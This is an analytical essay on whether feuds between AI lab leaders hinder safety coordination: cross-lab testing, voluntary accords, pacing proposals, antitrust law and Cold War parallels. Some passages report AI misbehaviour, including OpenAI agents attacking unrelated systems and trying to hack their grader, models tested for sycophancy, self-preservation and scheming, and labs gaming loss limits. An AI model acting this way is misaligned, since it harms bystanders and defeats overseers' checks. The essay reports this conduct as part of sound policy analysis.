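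The executives agreed to sign the White House accord of September 2026 despite their quarrels. Mark Zuckerberg drafted it and Huang helped win the labs' support, according to Stan (2026), in *Jensen Huang questioned Dario Amodei's AI warnings at the White House*. Just after the executives had agreed to sign, Huang and others questioned Amodei about his public warnings, and he replied that honesty was important. They could sign without settling the argument because the accord was voluntary and created no new law, as Huang wanted, whereas a binding testing law would have forced them to settle it.

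## What rival labs have agreed on despite the quarrels

The frontier labs cooperated on safety several times before September 2026, and OpenAI and Anthropic took part in nearly all of these efforts despite the feud between their chief executives. Most of the agreements required little of the companies, and outsiders could seldom check whether a company complied.

### Statements, standards and shared warnings

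In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis all signed it. Elon Musk was not among the first signatories, although the organisers had invited him. The signatories made no specific commitments, but each of the three leaders learned that the other two were willing to call the danger extreme in public, which is useful to know before proposing anything more demanding.

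The labs have also agreed on technical standards for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks using other software. In November 2024, Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting a model to outside tools and data. OpenAI adopted it the following March, and Google soon said it would too. In December 2025, Anthropic handed the protocol to a new foundation that it had set up with OpenAI and the payments company Block. The labs needed little trust in each other to agree on this, because anyone can check whether a product works with the standard, and a company that abandons it mostly inconveniences its own customers. Pride also didn't stop Altman from adopting a protocol invented by Amodei's company.

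Staff at rival labs supported Anthropic when the Pentagon declared it a supply-chain risk in February 2026. In addition to the open letter from Google and OpenAI employees, more than 30 people from the two companies backed Anthropic's lawsuit against the Defense Department in a March court brief. They signed as individuals, and their employers gave up nothing. Axios' *The death of AI idealism* (2026) notes that rival companies "swooped in" and accepted the "all lawful use" terms that Anthropic had refused. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s*, OpenAI said its contract had more safeguards than Anthropic's, including one against mass domestic surveillance.

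OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the next year. Members voluntarily tell one another about vulnerabilities and threats, but they don't share unreleased models, and Musk's xAI is not a member, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*. Outsiders and other members can't easily tell what a company has withheld.

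The clearest sign that members do share information came in April 2026, when Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that the three labs were using the forum to detect Chinese companies distilling their models. This cooperation protects each lab's revenue from shared competitors, so it is a weaker test of trust than telling a rival about a dangerous flaw in one's own model would be.

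### The Seoul commitments

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the Chinese lab Zhipu. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework would state what level of risk the company would consider intolerable and how it would stay below that level. Each company also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not stay below that level.

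On paper this was a conditional limit on the pace of development, but each company set its own threshold and judged for itself whether a model had crossed it. Outsiders could check only whether the companies published their frameworks. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta did so on time. xAI had only a draft ready for the Paris summit, missed its own deadline for the final version, and finished it in August 2025. That month, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro without promptly publishing its safety tests, but Google said it was keeping them.

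Two of the labs have since weakened their promises to hold back. In April 2025, OpenAI said it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a pledge not to train more capable models unless it could guarantee adequate protections in advance. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors raced ahead. Labs in an assurance game can be expected to act this way when they doubt the others will cooperate. OpenAI and Anthropic would probably have the same doubts about competitors run by strangers.

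### The 2025 cross-testing exercise

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic let each other look for faults in their models and publish what they found. According to AI News, each gave the other special API access with some of the usual safeguards relaxed. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, while Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini. *OpenAI and Anthropic Stress-Tested Each Other's AI* (Crouse, 2025) lists most of these models. All of them were already on sale, so a paying customer could have run many of the same tests. The labs' main concessions were the relaxed safeguards and the risk of embarrassment.

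Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* reports that Anthropic tested OpenAI's models for traits including sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), self-preservation and willingness to help people do harm. Anthropic's researchers used an AI system to hold long simulated conversations with the models. They found that o3 behaved at least as well as Anthropic's own models overall. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did worse and were too willing to help simulated users do things such as make drugs or plan attacks. Every model except o3 was sycophantic to some extent.

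OpenAI tested whether Claude followed its developer's instructions over a user's, resisted jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safeguards), made up facts, or schemed against the people it worked for. Claude prioritised instructions well. Both labs' reasoning models resisted jailbreaks better than GPT-4.1, according to ETCentric's *Anthropic and OpenAI Report Findings of Joint AI Safety Tests* (2025), though Claude did somewhat worse than o3. On factual questions, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70 per cent of the time. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini answered far more often but got more answers wrong.

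Both labs published results favorable to the other. A lab that wanted only to damage its competitor would have had little reason to do so, which is some evidence that the testers acted in good faith.

Safety researchers ran the exercise, and Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, and Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, publicly advocated for it. There is no sign that Altman and Amodei negotiated it themselves, although they presumably had to allow it. Zeff (2025) reports in *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models* that Zaremba argued such collaboration was becoming more important.

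Between the safety tests and their publication on 27 August, Anthropic cut OpenAI off from Claude for breaking its terms of service. Zaremba told TechCrunch that this involved a different team at OpenAI and had nothing to do with the tests. Carlini said he wanted OpenAI's safety researchers to have access again in future. Apparently, people who trust one another can keep at least a small project going while their companies fight over something else.

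### The abandoned contract of 2026

Early in 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic and their lawyers discussed turning the experiment into a legally binding agreement. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI* first reported the talks that September, and 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试* summarises the proposed terms in Chinese. Each lab would test the other's models for vulnerabilities or dangers. Each would get API access to models already on sale, but not to unreleased ones, and would promise not to keep the other's data.

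The labs never signed the deal. They dropped it "for unknown reasons", according to a summary of the reporting that Ehsan (2026) cites in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*. Ehsan, an investment writer who draws on no inside information, suggests that liability, trade secrets and distillation stood in the way.

The liability argument is that a rival's written warning about a model would help anyone who later sued, because the lab could hardly claim ignorance if it released the model anyway and the model hurt someone. When Musk proposed a similar scheme in September, he said that "the liability in that case would be enormous". He presumably meant that labs would heed the warnings, but a company's lawyers might conclude that it was safer not to receive any.

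The 2025 exercise shows why lawyers might worry. On 26 August, the parents of a teenager who had killed himself sued OpenAI over what ChatGPT had told him. The next day, as part of the exercise, OpenAI's closest competitor published evidence that several OpenAI models were sycophantic. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public in 2026, which gave them another reason to be careful about written warnings. But labs already record and publish their own faults, so a rival's report would add to a risk they already run. Outside testing might even help a lab show a court that it had been careful.

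Trade secrets seem a poor explanation for the failure of this contract. A tester with API access sees a model's answers, as customers do, but not its code, training data or weights. The tester might learn more than customers about where a model's safeguards fail, but both labs had accepted that in 2025. Secrecy would be a much greater obstacle to testing unreleased models, because a rival would learn what was coming and roughly how good it was.

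Distillation is a more serious worry, and the ban on keeping data suggests that the negotiators considered it. Such a ban is hard to verify once the answers are on a competitor's computers. But the contract could also have limited the number of questions, so distillation probably wasn't the only reason the contract failed.

The evidence that personal distrust ended the talks is circumstantial. Anthropic's Super Bowl advertisements and Amodei's leaked memo about OpenAI both date from early 2026. If the talks collapsed in the days after the leak, distrust would be a much more plausible cause, but nobody has published the date of the collapse, and no reporter has named distrust as the reason. Altman and Amodei were also already on bad terms in 2025, when the first exercise went ahead.

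The draft would have given the labs about as much access as they had already given each other, so the main change was its legal force. This is weak evidence that the cause was liability or another legal concern. But a continuing programme would also have exposed each lab to more tests, on more capable models, than a single pilot. Another possible cause is that both labs already let a US government body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test their models. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI made voluntary agreements with it in 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Enters the Political Mainstream & Musk Loses OpenAI Lawsuit*. A government tester has no competing product to improve, so the labs may have decided that they no longer needed each other's tests.

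### Musk's proposal

Musk wants the labs to go further than the abandoned contract. In July 2026, he told The Economist that the leading companies should hold a call every few weeks to discuss safety and give one another a week or two of early access to new models. "Competitors can keep each other honest," he said. He would have the government step in only if a company ignored a problem that others had raised. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that when asked about Altman, Musk said "if we have to talk, we'll talk".

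Musk repeated the idea at the All-In Summit, a technology conference, on 14 September. *Elon Musk's AI Safety Plan* (Abdullahi, 2026) lists the participants he named as xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and several leading Chinese companies. Each would let the others run their own safety tests on a new model before its release. Musk compared the current system to "grading your own homework". In a Chinese transcript in 李's *马斯克提出AI安全新思路*, he says the labs could start immediately without waiting for new regulation. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who now runs Microsoft's AI work, called cross-testing "the smartest safety idea in months", according to Ehsan.

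When an interviewer asked whether companies would use the tests to steal from one another, Musk answered that any theft would be visible in the logs. He was partly right, since Anthropic has used its own records to accuse Chinese labs of distillation. But a suspicious number of questions is easier to spot in logs than what a rival's engineers learned from reading a few hundred answers. Musk's reassurance was also awkward because he had admitted in court that xAI had partly distilled OpenAI's models.

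A rival could also raise false alarms. If any tester could delay a release by two weeks by reporting a danger, a lab that wanted a competitor to fail would be tempted to report one every time. Musk's history with Altman would make OpenAI suspicious even of an honest report from xAI. Requiring a second lab to reproduce the fault before any delay would remove most of this temptation. Musk's scheme has an advantage here over a deal between two labs, because with five or more testers one hostile report would stand out.

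Self-interest may explain part of his proposal. xAI does not belong to the Frontier Model Forum, and the proposal would give it an early look at models that have often been better than its own. In return, xAI would have to show Grok, its own model, to its rivals, which is a real concession but probably a smaller one than OpenAI or Anthropic would make.

### Commercial deals between hostile labs

Musk used to call Anthropic "Misanthropic", but on 6 May 2026 Anthropic announced that it would rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre owned by Musk's SpaceX. Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* gives the capacity as more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. Musk wrote that he had spent much of the previous week with senior people at Anthropic and "was impressed" by their efforts to make Claude good for humanity, according to Willison's *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data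 center deal* (2026).

Commercial reasons were at least as important. Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, cited a Bloomberg report that SpaceX had struggled to connect Colossus 1 to its other data centres because of delays and mismatched chips. SpaceX had already moved its own training to a newer site, and Anthropic needed more chips to keep up with demand for Claude.

In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing capacity until May 2029, nearly $45 billion in all (Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026)). By November, several amendments had raised the maximum to $120.5 billion, and Anthropic expected to pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX had delivered all the capacity, according to 钛媒体's *Anthropic披露：已与SpaceX签订最高1205亿美元英伟达GPU算力协议* (2026). Other hostile or formerly hostile companies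 trade too. Google rents computing capacity from SpaceX, and OpenAI, founded partly out of fear of Google, began renting it from Google in 2025.

These contracts are good evidence that leaders will make deals with rivals they dislike when they gain from it, but they don't show that the enmity has gone away. In the earlier model, a leader with enmity e accepts a deal if his own gain is larger than e times his rival's. If renting out Colossus were worth $1 billion a month to SpaceX and $2 billion to Anthropic (both figures are invented), Musk would accept at any e below 0.5, so he could dislike Anthropic a good deal and still sign. His quarrel with Altman might have made the deal more attractive, because a stronger Anthropic is bad for OpenAI. Renting the same chips to OpenAI would be a harder test of whether self-interest can outweigh enmity.

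The companies also wrote contracts that require little trust. SpaceX would notice at once if Anthropic stopped paying, as would Anthropic if the chips stopped working. Originally either side could leave on 90 days' notice. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic and SpaceX*, found that the later terms moved the earliest date for giving notice from about August 2026 to January 2027 for one agreement and March 2027 for another. Accepting a longer commitment suggests that the companies were satisfied with each other, or at least needed each other more. Anthropic also has large contracts with Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so losing SpaceX would hurt but not shut it down.

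Musk also wrote that SpaceX could reclaim the chips if Anthropic's AI "engages in actions that harm humanity", and Willison points out that Musk would presumably decide what counts. In November, after reports that Anthropic might stop renting in mid-2027, Musk said SpaceX would be happy to have the capacity back but that he expected the opposite (凤凰网's *马斯克回应Anthropic或不续租SpaceX算力* (2026)). A lab that loses a supplier gets some warning and can look for another, but a lab that pauses while a rival secretly trains may find out only when the rival releases a better model. The lab that pauses also isn't paid $3 billion a month to take that risk.

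## The 2026 calls to slow AI development

Anthropic and SpaceX could do business despite Musk's old insults because both gained from the deal immediately. Slower AI development would cost the labs money at first and help them only if their rivals slowed down too. In September 2026, the leaders of four labs said they wanted to slow down anyway. Their actions over the next three months are the best test so far of whether their quarrels prevent agreements.

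### Before 12 September

Employees had asked for help with pacing in July. John Schulman, who had worked at OpenAI, Anthropic and Thinking Machines, said he signed *Pacing the Frontier* because it "helps establish common knowledge" that the labs might need to coordinate. In an assurance game, each lab has to be willing to slow down if the others do, and also has to know that the others are willing. Schulman wanted the labs to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

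That summer, a large group of OpenAI's AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program grading them. People call this the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident. Hugging Face is a company that hosts many open AI models. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was small, but Amodei thought more capable agents with the same faults could have caused a catastrophe. He noted that similar but less severe incidents had happened at other labs, including Anthropic.

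Members of Congress, less than eight weeks from elections, also begged Speaker Mike Johnson to keep the House in session and act on AI. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to force a pause and outlaw the most advanced systems. Berkowitz suggested that publicly putting safety first might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on someone else's terms. All the labs had this incentive, whatever their leaders thought of one another.

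### Nine hours on a Saturday

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* at 10 a.m. Eastern time. About an hour later, Musk quoted it on X and wrote "Dario is right". At 12.30 p.m., Altman wrote that he agreed with Amodei "that we need to pace the frontier". Hassabis wrote at 7 p.m. that the direction was correct but the details "need working through".

The three endorsements differ in value. Berkowitz writes that Musk had pointedly stayed out of industry-wide calls to slow down, but Musk had signed the 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause. Hassabis had stopped running Google DeepMind the month before, so he could not commit Google on his own. Altman had told Fortune the previous day that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. He had therefore already made a real sacrifice before he read Amodei's essay, unless he saw a draft.

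Altman and Musk had faced each other in court that spring, and Amodei had called OpenAI's public statements "mendacious" in a memo a few months before. Their feuds evidently did not stop them from agreeing in public within hours. But a post on X requires almost no sacrifice, and a leader who intended to keep racing could have written the same words.

### What Amodei proposed

Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind about the pace of development. One was the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers, possibly causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The other was recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build the next generation of AI. He thought this had made progress drastically faster since about the summer and could make it too fast for people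 to understand and control the results.

He wanted companies to take enough time to make their models safe, and outside evaluators to confirm that they had, but he did not want training to stop. He thought the 2023 proposal for a pause had made little sense because the models of the time were too simple for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones. Now he believed an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

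His plan had three steps, which could overlap or happen out of order. The first was for every frontier lab to admit embedded evaluators, as Anthropic had promised to do. The evaluators would check the lab's commitments, report incidents, and help assess its training methods as well as its finished models. The second was for labs in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked" progress, with government help where the law was an obstacle. The third was for democratic governments to seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

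By November, Amodei wanted legislation, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he proposed five elements for it. Labs would have to assess the risks of their models, have the models tested and audited, and allow embedded evaluators. Speed limits would keep AI from taking over its own improvement entirely, and further rules would pace the frontier as a whole. He still considered it "both infeasible and undesirable" to stop or pause AI development altogether.

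The parts of the plan had advanced very unevenly by early December.

| Proposal | What had happened |
|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic committed itself on 12 September and has started. Six companies made a looser promise at the White House to use outside auditors or evaluators. |
| Common safety standards | Musk, Altman and Hassabis endorsed Amodei's general direction. The only joint document is voluntary. |
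| Limits on the rate of progress | The same three endorsed the idea, but the labs have announced no common limit. OpenAI and Anthropic have each delayed some of their own work. |
| Antitrust waiver | Amodei asked for one. |
| Agreement with China | Amodei hopes for one. The White House has taken steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents. |

Every step in the table that required a sacrifice came from a single lab acting alone. A lab needs little trust in its rivals to take such a step, because it can reverse the step if they don't follow.

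### The objections

David Sacks, Trump's adviser, answered late that Saturday. He dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. Otherwise, he wrote, the call was "just another bid for regulatory capture — or an election-season psyop". He had also spent the day promoting the argument that a slowdown would let America's adversaries catch up. But if slowing down helps adversaries such as China, Sacks should not want the labs to do it voluntarily either.

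The labs have partly met his challenge. Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next model. Altman and Brockman wrote on 30 November that OpenAI had paused the training and evaluation of its top models in September "at a real competitive cost", according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). Both delays are some evidence of sincerity. But OpenAI described its pause more than two months later and named no outsider who had checked it, so competitors who doubt Altman's word have little reason to change their minds.

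Amodei accepts much of the argument about China and does not want American companies to slow down by more than their lead over China. He also wants the United States to keep its chip controls while seeking cooperation on safety. The argument limits how long the American labs can slow down without China, but it isn't a reason to reject a shorter delay. It would apply equally if the leaders of the American labs were close friends.

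Dave Karpf, who has long written about technology executives' manifestos, objected from the other side in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). He agreed that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but asked whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race, had just had two profitable quarters in a row, and was preparing to sell shares. A company in that position might want to slow the race while it is ahead.

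Amodei could reply that his first step bound only Anthropic and that he later asked for laws covering everyone. A lab that is behind may also want a slowdown, hoping to catch up, so self-interest doesn't distinguish the leaders very well. Karpf's point still matters for trust, because if Altman suspected that Amodei supported pacing only because Anthropic was ahead, he should expect that support to end once OpenAI took the lead.

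President Trump objected mainly to regulation. Basu reported that on the day the companies signed the White House accord, Trump promised not to "stifle" a technology he said would eclipse the Industrial Revolution, and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". His position made a binding limit less likely, because companies that want one can't impose it on a lab that refuses, and the government had shown little interest in doing so.

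### Competition law

Six days after Amodei's essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They claimed that the leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, the Associated Press (2026) reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*. Such an agreement could leave customers with worse products than they would otherwise have had, or delay better ones.

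The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, but it allows competitors to reach the same decision independently. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that plaintiffs need more than parallel conduct to bring a case alleging such an agreement. Four leaders endorsing the same essay is mostly parallel conduct, so the subscribers would need evidence of something more. They may want to know more about the safety work with Google DeepMind and Anthropic that OpenAI's Chris Lehane mentioned in September, though he did not say that the three companies had agreed on a pace.

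An agreement to limit the pace would be much harder to defend under antitrust law. In 1978, the Supreme Court rejected a professional society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe engineering, so labs can't count on a court to accept AI safety as a justification for restraining competition. Amodei asked for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. Altman said safety work need not wait for a waiver. That is probably true of research and of steps a lab takes alone, but it is less obviously true of a shared limit.

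The labs were worrying about antitrust law before September, which counts against the suspicion that they are using it as an excuse. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) describes real concern inside the labs that working together would attract regulators' attention, and quotes Anthropic asking for guidance on what kinds of safety coordination the law allows. After Anthropic raised the possibility of a coordinated and verified pause, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) warned that antitrust law might prevent one.

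### The White House accord

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. Microsoft and Amazon, which both build models and rent computing power to other labs, did not sign, and neither did any Chinese company.

Musk, Amodei, Zuckerberg, Pichai and Jensen Huang attended the meeting, and Brockman represented OpenAI, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026). Altman gave the main speech at OpenAI's developer conference that day, which is a simpler explanation for his absence than a wish to avoid Amodei or Musk. OpenAI and Musk's company both signed the pact, even though Musk had told Brockman five months earlier that Brockman and Altman would soon be the most hated men in America.

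The accord set no limit on pace, but its vague reference to future "laws or regulations" left room for stricter rules later. Amodei could therefore support it as a first step, while Sacks presented it as the companies "accepting responsibility" for safety. The president had also invited the signatories, and refusing to sign in front of him would have been awkward and possibly expensive. So the accord shows that rivals will sign an undemanding document when someone powerful asks them to, but it is little evidence of what they would agree to among themselves.

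### Putting evaluators inside a lab

Anthropic acted fairly quickly on its own commitment. On 15 October, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a team from METR the access Amodei had promised. SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture were also working as evaluators, and Anthropic was in early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face. Anthropic said that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess.

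The first results came on 5 November, when METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. An evaluator that publicly disagrees with a company is more useful to that company's rivals than one that confirms everything.

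Those rivals still can't check METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day, disclosed that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This is reasonable, since publishing the details might speed up the race that Anthropic wants to slow. METR could say what kinds of evidence were missing and whether its conclusions depended on them.

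With this arrangement, OpenAI needs to trust METR's competence and independence, but it doesn't need to trust Amodei. That is probably easier, because METR doesn't compete with either company. The arrangement would be even more useful if the same evaluators worked inside several labs, because they could compare what they saw without telling any lab the others' secrets.

### Limits based on perplexity

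A shared limit on pace needs something to measure. Computing power is an obvious candidate, but labs keep getting more out of the same number of chips. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* on 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), suggested measuring how well a model predicts text. He published figures that OpenAI had long kept private and proposed using them to help set shared safety standards. Altman and Brockman supported limits of this kind eight days later.

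A language model gives a probability to every word fragment that might come next. Its loss is the average of −log *p* over a large body of text, where *p* is the probability it gave to the fragment that actually came next. Its perplexity is the exponential of its loss, and lower is better for both. OpenAI measures loss on internal code that it keeps out of training, and only after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge amount of text. The Rupture Brief reports that the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and that models began solving open mathematical problems when it reached about 0.76. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1, which means the typical probability given to the right fragment rose from 37 to 47 per cent.

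Under the proposal, each lab would promise not to cross a common limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reached a set milestone. Each lab could make the promise separately, which might be easier to defend in an antitrust case than a signed contract.

Anthropic replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan called Pachocki's article "a valuable contribution", published Anthropic's own loss figures in return, and offered to work on shared measures. But he thought loss had serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

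His main objection was that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards models for good results on practice tasks. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of overall capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026). A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

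Kaplan also argued that a lab could stay within the limit by making its loss look worse without weakening its model. And if a limit covered only pretraining, labs would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. He proposed also tracking a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. Another problem is that each lab measures loss on its own code, so OpenAI's 0.76 would not be comparable to the same figure at Anthropic.

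An Anthropic founder's criticism of OpenAI's idea need not reflect rivalry, since Pachocki had already acknowledged that the measure leaves out later training and is hard to compare across labs, and people outside both companies raised similar problems. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov studied downloadable models and found that, among those with the same perplexity, capability still rose about 52 per cent as fast as it did at the frontier of such models. Ivanov doubts anyone can assume that this holds for the leading labs, but if it does, a limit on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress.

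Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, illustrated the cheating problem with a model that never uses the letter Z. Such a model could be extremely capable but have infinite perplexity, because it would give zero probability to some text that does occur. Auditors would spot this easily, but there are probably subtler tricks. Larsen, Lifland and Westover concluded that a limit would have to rely on either company good faith or competent auditors who could read the companies' training methods and data. They thought a third party could fairly easily create a shared test for all the labs, and they supported Pachocki's proposal despite its faults, provided a reasonable outsider judged compliance.

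They also worried that labs would keep discovering better training methods that the limit prevented them from using. A lab that broke the agreement could then catch up very quickly. In the assurance game described earlier, raising the payoff for cheating a cooperator from 3 to 3.5 raises the trust a lab needs from 67 to 80 per cent. Unused discoveries could raise that payoff, so labs might need more trust in one another the longer an agreement lasted.

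The exchange between the two scientists is more encouraging than the proposal. Pachocki acknowledged that his figures gave competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's progress, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thanked the company for publishing them even though this put it at a real disadvantage. Twelve days later, Kaplan published figures for Anthropic. This resembles the early round in Kydd's theory, where each side risks enough to show good intentions but not enough to suffer badly if the other side exploits it. Both men had signed the employees' statement in July, and they exchanged figures while their companies' chief executives remained on bad terms. But neither could check the other's figures, so a binding limit would still need the outside verification that Kaplan supports and The Rupture Brief found missing from OpenAI's two essays.

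### The obstacles people named

The participants and critics named many obstacles to a coordinated slowdown. The table groups them, and some people appear more than once.

| Obstacle | Named by | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement and verification | The employees behind *Pacing the Frontier*, Amodei, Pachocki, Kaplan, Larsen and colleagues, Ivanov, The Rupture Brief | 7 |
| Money and commercial competition | The employees, Amodei, Altman and Brockman, Karpf, Berkowitz, Huamani and Chan | 6 |
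| China or foreign competition | The employees, Amodei, Sacks, Berkowitz, Huamani and Chan | 5 |
| Competition law | Amodei, Felstead, *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* | 3 |
| Helping rivals by revealing secrets | Anthropic, Pachocki | 2 |
| Doubts about the companies' motives | Sacks, Karpf | 2 |
| Unclear terms | Hassabis, Berkowitz | 2 |
| Opposition from President Trump | Huamani and Chan | 1 |
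| Feuds between the leaders | Berkowitz | 1 |

Personal distrust therefore comes up far less often than measurement, money or China, and less often than law. Berkowitz mentioned the feuds only as something the leaders had set aside. Murgia asked in the title of an article whether they could. If that title counts as a mention, the total is two, both by journalists.

The leaders have good reasons not to mention distrust even if it matters a great deal to them. If a chief executive said he could not trust Altman's word, he would insult someone whose cooperation he needed. He might also look petty for letting an old quarrel get in the way of preventing a catastrophe. Anthropic became a listed company in November, and all four labs named in the subscribers' suit have lawyers to satisfy, so their leaders must be careful what they say about one another. It is much easier for them to say that a limit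 needs better verification, which can be a polite way of saying they expect a rival to cheat.

But the demand for verification isn't good evidence of a personal grudge either. Larsen and colleagues also wanted auditors, and any sensible lab would want them before risking its position on a competitor's word, even if the competitor were run by strangers. A lab that refused terms from one rival but accepted the same terms from another would be better evidence. None of the leaders is publicly known to have done this between September and early December, but the labs have not yet offered one another terms demanding enough that a lab might refuse them.

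## Personal relations between leaders in Cold War arms control

The United States and the Soviet Union repeatedly offered each other arms control terms demanding enough that the other side might refuse, which the AI labs have not done so far. Many of the records are now open, so historians know a fair amount about what the leaders thought of each other at the time. Relations ranged from near-friendship to contempt, and the agreements did not correspond very closely to how well the leaders got along.

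### Eisenhower and Khrushchev

In September 1959, Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev visited President Dwight Eisenhower at Camp David. Llewellyn Thompson, the American ambassador in Moscow, saw the two men together and believed the contact had done some good, according to the National Security Archive (2018).

By the spring of 1960, their governments were close to agreeing on a ban on nuclear tests. Burr and Montford (2003) write in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* that the leaders only had to settle how many inspections each country would allow and how long both would suspend small underground tests. They might have settled both points at a summit in Paris that May.

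On 1 May, Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane. Khrushchev at first gave Eisenhower the chance to blame his subordinates, but Eisenhower took responsibility and refused to apologise, and the summit collapsed. Khrushchev had praised Eisenhower's good intentions at home after Camp David, so their rapport may have made the flight harder to forgive. His disappointment was well founded, because Eisenhower had approved the flight himself.

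### Kennedy and Khrushchev

John F. Kennedy's first summit with Khrushchev, in Vienna in June 1961, went badly. Kennedy said afterwards that Khrushchev had "just beat the hell out of me". In *Social bonding in diplomacy*, Holmes and Wheeler (2019) think this meeting helped persuade Khrushchev that he could put nuclear missiles in Cuba.

The resulting crisis ended in October 1962, when Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles in return for a public American promise not to invade Cuba and a secret one to remove American missiles from Turkey. The president's brother Robert gave the secret promise orally and would not put it in writing. The United States had removed the missiles from Turkey by the following April. Khrushchev had relied on the word of President Kennedy, whom he had bullied 16 months earlier, though American military superiority left him few alternatives.

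On 20 June 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to connect Washington and Moscow by teleprinter. Simon and Simon, in *Trusting through the Moscow-Washington Hotline*, argue that this hotline lets leaders trust each other temporarily during a crisis, provided they use it privately and only for crises. They find it most useful when the leaders have not developed personal trust.

A test ban was harder to agree on. Instruments could detect an explosion in the air from far away, but American officials thought the instruments could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake. The officials at first wanted 20 inspections a year of suspicious sites in the Soviet Union. Later they thought 8 to 10 would be enough, and Kennedy would have considered 5 or 6. According to the Arms Control Association, Khrushchev dropped his absolute opposition to inspections in a letter to Kennedy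 on 19 December 1962, but he would allow only two or three.

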